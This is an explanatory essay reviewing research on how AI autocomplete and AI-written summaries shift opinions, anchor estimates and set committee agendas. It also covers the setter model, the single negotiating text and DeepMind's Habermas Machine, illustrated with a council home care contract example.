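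To account for such differences, the second experiment measured the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 suggested text that leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. For example, when one participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while those without it did not.

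Everyone in these experiments was writing their own opinion, whereas the home care officer is editing a finished summary for other people and may have no opinion on the contract. That could make the officer easier to influence, because the officer has no settled view to compare with the draft, or harder, because the officer doesn't have to take a side. These experiments weren't designed to settle the point, but one that used finished summaries could. There is also some evidence that professionals can keep their own judgment when they work with AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help could not be reliably told apart from those of physicians without it.

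The researchers also can't tell whether the shift in opinion lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use, because they measured opinions soon after the writing. Even a short-lived shift might affect a committee, since the officer may finish the brief in the afternoon and answer the chair's questions about it the next morning.

### Noticing the bias, and being warned about it

Roughly three-quarters of the participants who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also said it had not influenced their thinking or argument. Jakesch and colleagues had found that only 10 per cent of writers who agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were one-sided, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. An officer who already favours renewing the contract is therefore probably the wrong person to check a brief for a slant towards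 renewal.

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before they started that the assistant was biased, and told others right after they finished. Neither message reduced the shift, which surprised the researchers because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. They wonder whether a warning would have to appear next to each biased suggestion to work.

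Röttger and colleagues got a similar result for editing. They showed a new group of writers a pop-up message before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. Some messages made a specific point, for example that AI tends to make a person's political opinion seem more extreme. The messages had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or which version they preferred.

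A possible reason is that a general warning doesn't identify the sentence that needs changing. Mor Naaman, a researcher on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

### Why writing with AI might change opinions

The suggestions seem to do more than supply arguments the writer hadn't thought of, since reading the arguments in a list influenced people less. Jakesch and colleagues also point out that new arguments should persuade people gradually, whereas the writing in their experiment leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. However, participants read the list once, before they began, while the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote, so some of the difference may come from repetition or timing.

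Suggestions may also bring some arguments to mind so readily that people overlook others. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,291 writing sessions from the social media experiment for signs of this. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 65 per cent higher odds of writing about it in their own words, not counting any text they accepted. That figure may exaggerate the effect, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone already writing about loneliness was likely to get suggestions about loneliness. But the researchers also interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar assistant, and one said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without it. This explanation fits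 the shift among people who accepted nothing, since they had read the suggestions too.

Another possibility is that people persuade themselves by writing. They may infer their opinion from what they have just written, or adjust it to match. This would help explain why autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list. Self-persuasion would also apply to editing if editors come to regard the draft's claims as their own, and the interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest they might. One participant accepted the sentence "overall, social media is good for society" but deleted "overall", unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The edit expressed doubt but left the assistant's claim in place. Others added examples from their own lives to the assistant's points. They felt in control because they could always change the text.

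Self-persuasion can't easily account for the people who rejected every suggestion, unless the suggestions also affected what they wrote in their own words. The suggestions sometimes had the opposite effect. Two interviewees said a suggestion they disagreed with made them want to argue against it.

Finally, writers may treat the assistant's view as an expert's, or as the acceptable thing to say. Most participants in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues credited the assistant with expertise, and only 15 per cent of those who disagreed with it said it lacked knowledge. However, their comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to agree with it. The failed warnings also count somewhat against this explanation, because learning that an adviser is biased should weaken the adviser's authority.

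The researchers didn't design either set of experiments to separate these explanations, and more than one could be right. If arguments shift opinion simply by coming to mind, just reading the draft is enough to influence the officer, however thoroughly they edit it. If people persuade themselves by writing, the greater risk comes from polishing the draft's argument and finding examples to support it.

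### Planted bias and ordinary models

The autocomplete experiments used a deliberately biased assistant. Jakesch and colleagues had people rate a sample of its suggestions, and 86 per cent of the full sentences supported the intended side. A model that an officer asks only for a summary will probably be less biased, and not always in the same direction, so half a point is a poor estimate of its effect on the officer.

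The study by Röttger and colleagues is more informative here because they planted no bias. They asked 10,017 other people to rate the paragraphs without telling them that AI had written some of them. Compared with the paragraphs the writers had written unaided, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident, even after the writers had edited them. The difference was smallest, but still present, when the model had only rewritten or improved the writer's own paragraph. All three models had much the same effect.

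These models made people sound more certain of the side they were already on, whereas a planted bias pushes everyone towards the same side. Writers whose own paragraphs were among the least confident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. A committee could easily lose useful information this way. If the officer has real doubts about the £400,000 and puts them in rough notes, the model may turn the notes into a firm recommendation, and the officer may approve it because it reads well.

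The writers didn't want to seem more extreme, rating the acceptability of this at 35 out of 100 on average, but they left most of the AI's text alone. Adding an instruction to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. The researchers then had the model write several versions and used a program to pick the one that should distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but people preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in only 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent. The chosen versions also sounded less clear and less confident, and writers like clarity and confidence. A developer who trains a model on user preferences therefore has little incentive to make its drafts more faithful to the writer's position.

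## How an AI summary influences the people who read it

The nine members of the home care committee did not help write the brief, and most of them have nothing to compare it with. The officer who edits the brief might persuade themselves by writing, but any influence it has on the members must come from reading it.

### Anchoring and framing before AI

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

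To compare such effects across questions with different units, Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed an anchoring index in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995):

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Suppose half of a large group of councillors read that renewing a contract would save £100,000, and the other half read that it would save £500,000. If their median estimates are £180,000 and £340,000, the index is 160,000 ÷ 400,000 = 0.4. For the wheel of fortune, it is 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36. A committee can't calculate its own index, because all its members have read the same figure.

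In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. Another group got the same options described in deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of that group chose the certain option.

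Both effects have replicated well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff et al., 2014) repeated the disease problem and four anchoring questions, such as one about the population of Chicago, with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four anchoring effects were larger than in the original research. The framing effect was about half its original size but still substantial.

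In the classic experiments, however, the researchers chose anchors and wordings that were far apart. A model that summarises a consultant's forecast will usually copy a figure from it, and two competent summaries of the same file rarely differ as much as "200 saved" and "400 die". The experiments are good evidence that a brief's numbers and wording can influence its readers, but they are a poor guide to how much an ordinary AI-drafted summary influences them.

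### Summaries of search results, history and reviews

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the twelve results on each page described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. About four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of the results, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers had told OpenAI's GPT-4o to write only about benefits or only about harms. They registered their main hypotheses in advance.

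The table gives the average shift towards the summary's side, compared with people who saw the same results without a summary. All three outcomes use six-point scales. The figure in brackets is Cohen's d, the shift divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary).

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 points (0.25) | 0.40 points (0.27) |
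| Intention to use it | 0.15 points (0.09), not significant | 0.35 points (0.21) |
| Support for a related policy | 0.06 points (0.04), not significant | 0.34 points (0.23) |

A d of 0.25 means that about 60 per cent of the people who read the summary were closer to its side than the average person who didn't, compared with 50 per cent if the summary had no effect. Summaries of harms had larger measured effects than summaries of benefits on the last two outcomes, but the difference was not significant, so it may be due to chance. The summary's position had a smaller effect than its presence. Placing it at the top shifted attitudes somewhat more, but not intentions or policy support.

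Policy support is the closest of these outcomes to a committee vote. As with autocomplete, a shift of this size would matter mainly for members who are nearly undecided. Participants also spent under five minutes on the study and couldn't click on the results, whereas a committee member can ask the officer a question.

The summaries in this experiment were one-sided by design. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) also tested summaries that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request. Their 1,912 participants read either Wikipedia's entries or the model's summaries about two little-known events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 over the representation of ethnic minorities. They then answered questions about labour strikes and about using school curricula to advance social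 justice. Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), answers averaged 3.47 among those who read Wikipedia and 3.57 among those who read the summaries written from the neutral request.

All the texts were factually accurate, so the difference came from emphasis and tone. It was small, at a tenth of a point. The researchers attribute the difference to a liberal slant in the model, but comparing two texts can't establish which one is slanted, and Wikipedia's entries aren't perfectly neutral. When the researchers told the model to write from a liberal perspective, readers of all political leanings shifted in that direction. The conservative version mainly influenced people who were already conservative.

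The experiment on product reviews by Alessa and colleagues produced a much larger effect. They added it after a peer reviewer objected that they had measured changes in tone but not whether these affect decisions. Seventy people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or a model's summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 83.7 per cent of cases after reading a summary and in 52.3 per cent after reading a review, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. They were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more. The paper's abstract gives the increase in likelihood of buying as 32 per cent, but this is the gap in percentage points, and the relative increase is 60 per cent.

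The researchers used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In their earlier tests of four models, only about 4 per cent of the summaries of Amazon reviews did this. The experiment therefore shows that a bad summary can have a large effect on a low-stakes decision, but it does not show what effect the other 96 per cent have. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how much the tone has to change before it affects a decision.

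Accurate numbers, such as "70 of the 100 respondents supported the closure", influence readers even when a committee asks for them to avoid vague or slanted wording. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated online discussions with AI summaries. Text summaries made polarised discussions look balanced, while percentages of commenters who agreed or disagreed made readers more likely to side with the majority. Percentages may suit a committee that wants to know how popular the closure is, but not one looking for the safest scheme.

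Summaries can also influence what people write next. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* describes two experiments in which participants who saw AI summaries of online discussions wrote better comments, but their comments were also closer in meaning to the summaries. For a committee, better contributions might be worth some loss of variety, unless a member who would have raised an important question, such as one about missed visits, no longer does.

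### Anchoring among experts

Most participants in these experiments knew little about the subject and had no responsibility for the outcome. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, a routine part of their work. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

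The researchers then used a regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best predict one number from others. It gave this result:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × expert's first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

If two experts make the same first estimate but one sees an AI figure ten points higher, that expert's final estimate will be about 4.4 points higher on average. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's figure was 0.48 rather than 0.41, and the weight on the expert's own estimate was 0.50 rather than 0.57. A member who skims the brief on the way to the meeting is probably closer to the countdown condition.

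The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample has at least 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one method of reading its DNA. On this question, the AI led experts to change a correct answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, and a wrong answer to a correct one in 29. An adviser can therefore make estimates more accurate on average while making yes-or-no decisions, the kind committees mostly make, slightly worse.

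The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. An expert's second estimate would have differed somewhat from the first even without the AI. Both that second estimate and the AI's figure depend on the true percentage of tumour cells, so the regression would give the AI's figure some weight even if the experts had never seen it. The study had no comparison group that estimated twice without AI, so it can't show how much of the 0.44 comes from this. The AI was also an image-recognition program that gave a single number, so the experiment is a better guide to the influence of a figure in a brief, such as the £400,000 saving, than to the influence of wording.

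### Knowledge, trust and access to the source

People who know a subject well are sometimes less influenced by AI. In the search experiment, summaries of benefits had less influence on the attitudes and intentions of people who were more familiar with the topic, but summaries of harms influenced attitudes about equally regardless of familiarity. The more experienced pathology experts relied less on the AI. Relying less on AI isn't always an advantage, because an experienced person may also ignore good advice.

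Whether a summary sways readers probably depends more on how strong their opinions already are than on how much they know. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers on the history experiment, told Dolan that they had deliberately chosen obscure events, and that well-known ones such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 would probably have shown no effect. Much of a committee's routine business is closer to the Seattle General Strike than to those attacks. Councillors tend to have opinions about closing a library, but few have one about renewing a home care contract until they read the brief.

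Xu and colleagues also found that the summaries had more influence on several outcomes among people who generally trusted AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked with 2,144 Americans about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Its effect on the belief was 28 per cent smaller when people were told that it was biased against their political party. These were conversations, which may persuade people more than summaries do. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) reports a weak link between knowing more about AI and being less influenced by a biased model.

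The evidence on access to the source is more encouraging, provided that people read the source. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to rate four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, that a friend had supposedly asked them to buy. Participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary and four real customer reviews in either order, and rated the product after each step. The researchers had edited Amazon's own summaries so that each product had a positive and a negative version covering the same features, for example by changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up".

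On a five-point scale, a summary shifted attitudes towards its side by about 0.9 points if people read it before the reviews, but only about 0.4 if they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the two disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews, even if they had read the summary first. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, perhaps partly because the seller's description had already given people a good impression, which left less room for a positive summary to improve it.

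Participants often underrated the summary. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 16 per cent of cases, although it had shifted their rating more than the reviews did in 27 to 28 per cent. Some of this gap may arise because participants were asked about helpfulness, which isn't quite the same as influence.

In the search experiment, the summary influenced people even though the results were on the same page. This may differ from what Wang and colleagues found because they showed each source separately and asked for a rating straight after it, which made the reviews harder to skip. Four short reviews are also much easier to read than a 340-page file. Attaching the file to the brief probably does little for members who never open it, but reading even a few of the original consultation responses might help.

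### Whether following a summary is a bias

A committee member may be right to change their mind after reading a good summary, because it contains information about the contract and someone who ignored it would usually judge worse. On this view, much of what researchers call anchoring is learning, and the experts who gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own were using a second opinion sensibly.

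There is a standard way to calculate how much weight a second opinion deserves. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the adviser this weight:

weight on the adviser = (your typical error)² ÷ [(your typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

When a member's own guess about the saving and the brief's figure are equally accurate, each should get a weight of 0.5. If the member's guess is typically off by £200,000 and the brief's figure by £100,000, the brief's figure should get a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. A member who knows nothing else about the contract should move nearly all the way to the brief's figure. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people tend to move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, so many of them may be using it too little.

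The objection is a good one, and it means that a shift in opinion is not always evidence of bias. It is strongest when the brief is accurate and the reader has little other information. But the formula assumes that the adviser has no consistent slant. If the model regularly leaves out the lower end of a range, its figures will tend to be too high, and a member who gives them a weight of 0.8 will take on most of that error.

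Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that people who worked with a biased AI became more biased themselves. Participants repeatedly judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy on average. After each answer, they saw the judgment of an AI that called too many groups sad, and could change their answer. Exactly half of the groups were sad. Participants called 49.9 per cent of the groups sad before working with the AI, 56.3 per cent while working with it, and 61.4 per cent by the end. These figures count only the answers they gave before seeing the AI's judgment of the same faces. Participants' judgments became less accurate, although the researchers note that learning from an AI can be "perfectly rational" for someone who believes that it is better than people at the task.

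A committee misled by a slanted brief makes the same poor decision whether its members were irrational or just trusting, but the two cases may call for different remedies. Members who trust the brief for good reasons need a better brief or better information about how reliable it is, while those whose estimates follow any number they see might do better to write down their own estimate before reading the brief.

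The clearest way to detect bias is to use an anchor that people know is irrelevant. Nobody can learn anything about the United Nations from a wheel of fortune, so its number should have no effect on their estimates. Researchers could adapt this test to AI summaries by telling some readers that the saving in the brief comes from another council's contract of a quite different size, then checking whether it still influences their estimates. The figure should reveal as little as possible about the contract in question.

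Another approach is to give people the same information in different orders. Someone who weighs the evidence consistently should end up with the same opinion either way. The stronger effect of summaries that came before the reviews doesn't necessarily show inconsistency, because the main analysis by Wang and colleagues measures how far people moved after each source. A reasonable person often moves less after the second source because they already know more. Comparing the final ratings of people who read the same summary and reviews in opposite orders would show whether the order affected their opinions.

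The search experiment comes closer to separating the two explanations, because the summaries contained no facts that weren't already in the results. People given the same results formed different attitudes depending on which summary they saw. But participants who didn't read all twelve results may have learned some of those facts from the summary. They may also have reasonably assumed that a summary would reflect the balance of the results. A quiz on the results would show who had read them, and telling participants that a coin toss had decided which side the summary covered would remove any reason to assume it was balanced.

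Researchers could also vary the AI's accuracy and show readers its track record. Readers who learn sensibly should give less weight to a model with larger errors, roughly as the formula predicts. The pathology experts relied less on the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, though it still influenced them. This is only partial evidence of good judgment, because they had no track record to consult and could not know for certain which estimates were wrong.

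Framing is harder to test because wording often carries real information. In *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals* (2003), the psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson showed that people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, and that listeners infer this from the wording. A councillor who reads "only 24 per cent reported a missed visit" may likewise infer that the officer expected a higher figure. That inference is sensible if an officer who knows the service chose the word "only", but the word may carry no information about the service if it came from a model's writing habits.

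## How the first draft sets the options a group considers

If the home care brief leaves out the in-house service proposed on page 212, the committee may judge the remaining options fairly and still miss the one most members would have preferred. Research on agenda-setting began separately in studies of news and studies of committees.

### Agenda-setting in the news and in committees

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the media version in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. They then measured how much local and national news covered each one. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97 for the issues that received major coverage.

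A correlation can't show which came first, since editors also cover what their readers care about. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested whether coverage changes what people care about in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982) by adding stories to the evening news that volunteers watched for a week. People who saw extra stories about weak national defences came to rate defence as a more important problem. A brief that devotes half its length to cost may similarly lead a committee to give cost more importance, as its members have fewer other sources on home care than voters have on defence.

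*Two Faces of Power* (1962), by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, argues that researchers who look only at who wins open disputes will miss the disputes that powerful people prevent. In one of its examples, a professor resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, so the minutes would show no disagreement. Bachrach and Baratz were mainly concerned with people who benefit from such silences, but a model can also keep an issue from being raised by leaving it out of a summary to save space.

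The order of votes can decide the result even when every option is available. Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on which aircraft to buy. They helped design the agenda as a series of questions that each ruled out some possible fleets, and the club chose the kind of fleet Plott and Levine wanted. They then ran laboratory experiments in which committees with the same preferences reached different decisions under different agendas. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) concluded that setting the agenda can by itself control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances". They added that nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

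A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the home care committee splits into three equal groups:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Renew | Tender | Run in-house |
| 3 | Tender | Run in-house | Renew |
| 3 | Run in-house | Renew | Tender |

Renewal beats a tender by six votes to three, a tender beats the in-house service by six to three, and the in-house service beats renewal by six to three. If the chair first puts the tender against the in-house service, the tender wins and then loses to renewal. If the chair first puts renewal against the tender, renewal wins and then loses to the in-house service. If members vote for the option they prefer at each step, the option introduced last wins.

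If the brief leaves out the in-house option, renewal wins by six to three. The result looks clear, although six of the nine members would have preferred the in-house option to renewal. Circular preferences like these may be unusual, but even without them, leaving out an option can change the outcome whenever that option would have won.

### The setter model

A drafter can also get a group to accept a proposal most members don't much like. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how far a proposal can depart from what voters want when one person makes a single proposal and everyone else can only accept or reject it. They had in mind officials such as a school superintendent who puts a budget to local voters. Their "agenda setter" wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps because he sincerely believes schools are valuable.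 If the voters reject the budget, a fallback applies, such as last year's budget.

Suppose a committee of nine votes on a yearly grant for road safety near schools. The grant is now £20,000. If the members are ranked by the size of grant they want, the fifth (the median member) wants £50,000. The officer who drafts the proposal wants £90,000. Each member prefers the current or proposed grant, whichever is closer to the amount they want, and accepts the draft if there is a tie.

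The current grant is £30,000 below what the median member wants, so this member will accept anything up to £30,000 above it:

highest grant that passes = median + (median − status quo) = 50 + (50 − 20) = 80

The four members who want more than £50,000 are also closer to £80,000 than to £20,000, so the draft passes by at least five votes to four. If anyone had proposed £50,000, a majority would have chosen it over £80,000.

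The result depends heavily on the fallback. The officer does best when the alternative is worst:

| Current grant | Highest grant that passes | Officer's draft |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £100,000 | £90,000 |
| £20,000 | £80,000 | £80,000 |
| £40,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| £50,000 or more | no increase passes | no change |

Romer and Rosenthal prove the general pattern without assuming that voters dislike overspending and underspending equally. They also find, in what they call a "seemingly perverse" result, that voters can be better off if the official is allowed to raise some tax without asking them. If all taxes require a vote, the fallback budget when voters reject a proposal is zero, so the official can threaten them with no schools at all. Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing the model in Oregon because each school district's fallback budget there depended on what it had spent in 1916.

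Committees face the same threat when a deadline is close. If a home care contract expires on Friday and the brief arrives on Thursday evening, rejecting the draft means nobody visits the clients on Saturday. Members will accept much that they dislike in the draft to avoid that.

### The cost of amending a draft

Most committees can amend a proposal, which ought to remove the officer's advantage. If members can amend freely, someone will propose £50,000 instead of £80,000 and win. No further amendment can beat £50,000, because the median member and everyone on one side of them will vote against any move to the other side. The grant therefore ends up at the amount the median member wanted, whatever the draft contained.

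However, amending a draft usually takes effort. A member has to read enough of the file to know what to change, find the words, persuade four others and perhaps hold up the meeting. Suppose the median member, who wants a grant of £50,000, would accept one up to £10,000 higher or lower to avoid all this. Any draft between £40,000 and £60,000 then stands, so an officer who wants £90,000 will write £60,000. If the median member would accept a difference of £30,000 or more to avoid amending, the officer can get £80,000 again, as if the committee had no right to amend.

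This calculation about amendments applies even when the drafter has no preferences, because the drafter's power comes from the effort it takes to change the draft. Preferences only determine how that power is used. Suppose a language model's draft puts the grant at £58,000 because a consultant's report with that figure happened to come first in the file. With the reports in another order, the draft might have put it at £44,000. The committee would approve either figure because neither is worth the trouble of amending, so the order of the files would change the grant by £14,000.

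Some evidence suggests that models with no stake in a decision still make different choices for a group. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave GPT, Claude and Qwen models a group's preferences and let them pick the outcome in 600 cases where two reasonable rules led to different answers. One rule adds up the members' ratings and picks the option with the highest total. GPT's choices fitted this rule in 79 per cent of cases, Qwen's in 81 per cent and Claude's in 53 per cent. In a second experiment with another kind of preferences, the figures were 58 per cent for GPT, 86 per cent for Qwen and 41 per cent for Claude. A committee that asks a model to recommend "the option that best reflects members' views" is therefore also letting it choose what "best" means, and the answer depends partly on which model the committee uses.

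Language models might also reduce the drafter's power by making amendments much easier to write. A member who dislikes a paragraph can ask a model for three alternatives. But this helps only with the wording. The member still has to persuade colleagues before the deadline, and members won't ask for amendments about information they don't know exists.

The model leaves out a lot, including persuasion and uncertainty about what other people want. Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Changing one of its assumptions can also make the drafter stronger. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (2023), Ali, Bernheim and colleagues let the setter make a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the previous vote. In their model, the setter always gets their favourite outcome, whatever the starting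 point, even though the voters look ahead. This holds when there are many ways to vary a proposal, as when a council divides a budget among several services. Under these conditions, a committee can vote on every revision and still end up with the drafter's preferred version.

### The single negotiating text

Mediators have long used the power of a draft deliberately. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury recommend that a mediator write one text and keep revising it, so that the parties don't each defend their own. Their best-known example is the Camp David negotiations between Egypt and Israel in September 1978. The American team listened to both sides and prepared a draft to which neither was committed. It asked them only to criticise the draft, then revised it. After thirteen days and about 23 drafts, the team recommended the result to both governments.

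Criticizing a draft is much easier than making a concession, so this method makes it easier to object. However, the mediator still decides how to answer each objection, and the parties can only accept or reject the final version. Some negotiations also make the text hard to change. At the United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, committee chairs produced an "Informal Single Negotiating Text" in 1975. The conference later decided that revisions needed "widespread and substantial support", so removing a clause that a single chair had put in the first version required the support of much of the conference.

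### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built an AI system that uses a similar procedure and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that free and rational discussion should lead to agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The system ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, so the experiments are now mainly of historical interest as a guide to what AI can write, but they remain some of the best evidence on what a group does with a draft that a machine keeps revising.

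The groups usually had five members, who never talked to one another. Each wrote a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine then worked in steps:

1. A language model writes many candidate statements for the group.
2. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's paragraph.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and selects the best candidates.
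4. The members rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine writes revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the members rank those.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers had one member act as mediator in each of 75 groups. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators couldn't revise their statements after criticism, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a good human mediator who could.

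After the criticism round, members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. In a separate test, they also preferred revisions that used their criticisms to revisions a machine made without those criticisms. A committee's objections can therefore improve an AI draft when the procedure makes it easy and expected for members to object.

#### Changes in agreement

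Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question. A group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority raises the score by 40, so eight points is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent in the first set of experiments.

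Members who only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together, which suggests that convergence depended on the shared statement. Who writes the statement may not matter much, since opinions converged by a similar amount in the rounds that a human mediator's statement won. The researchers treat that comparison as exploratory, but it fits earlier experience with single texts. When members had to choose which text best expressed their current view, they chose the group's final statement over their own original paragraph in two-thirds of rounds.

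#### Minority views

To see how much weight each side received, the researchers used a program to place every opinion and statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree". They then found the weight *w* that best fitted this equation:

statement's position = *w* × minority's position + (1 − *w*) × majority's position

Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. Apparently, these drafts mostly followed the majority's view and the minority objected. The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, but members' own opinions still moved towards the majority overall.

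A scale from "disagree" to "agree" can't represent a third option, though. In the Mill Lane consultation, ten people wanted a staffed crossing instead of the closure. A statement could fall at exactly the right point between supporters and opponents of the closure without mentioning the crossing. The weight of 0.36 is reassuring about how the machine balances two sides, but it doesn't show whether the machine includes every option people raised.

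Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) recognise a related problem in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. Their system holds a simulated election with equal votes, but the first model chooses the candidates. The original version had no special mechanism to make these candidates diverse, beyond preventing exact duplicates. Even if the votes are counted fairly, members can find that no candidate represents their views. The paper suggests that the set of candidates should reflect the mix of opinions in the group, and that members should be able to see and correct the system's predictions about them.

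### Later tests and criticism

The team ran the main replication itself, with two hundred people chosen to represent the British population. They used the machine in a virtual citizens' assembly over three weekly one-hour sessions. They liked its statements about as much as earlier participants had, and agreement rose again. Independent replications are hard to find. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly criticised the idea or built on it. *Habermolt* (2026) builds on it by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf to save them the reading and writing. In another experiment, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), a live AI facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, though it changed how groups divided money among charities.

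Much of the criticism is about whether agreement is the right goal. Even naming the machine after Habermas is disputed, because Volpe (2025), as summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), denies that he wanted discussion designed to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine overemphasises agreement and keeps participants apart. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, argue that such tools treat political conflicts as technical problems.

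The researchers partly answer this by noting that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing all its opinions. But a system designed to win approval can easily do so by stating only what everyone already accepts. The first Mill Lane summary ended with the point that both sides wanted children to get to school safely, which everyone could endorse but which doesn't help anyone decide about the road. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the machine might produce short, bland statements if it had to satisfy very large groups.

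To avoid this, they propose splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the results ten tables at a time. People could check the statements at each level far more easily than one summary of 1,000 opinions. But an idea with one supporter at each table might disappear at every table in the first round, even though 100 people support it.

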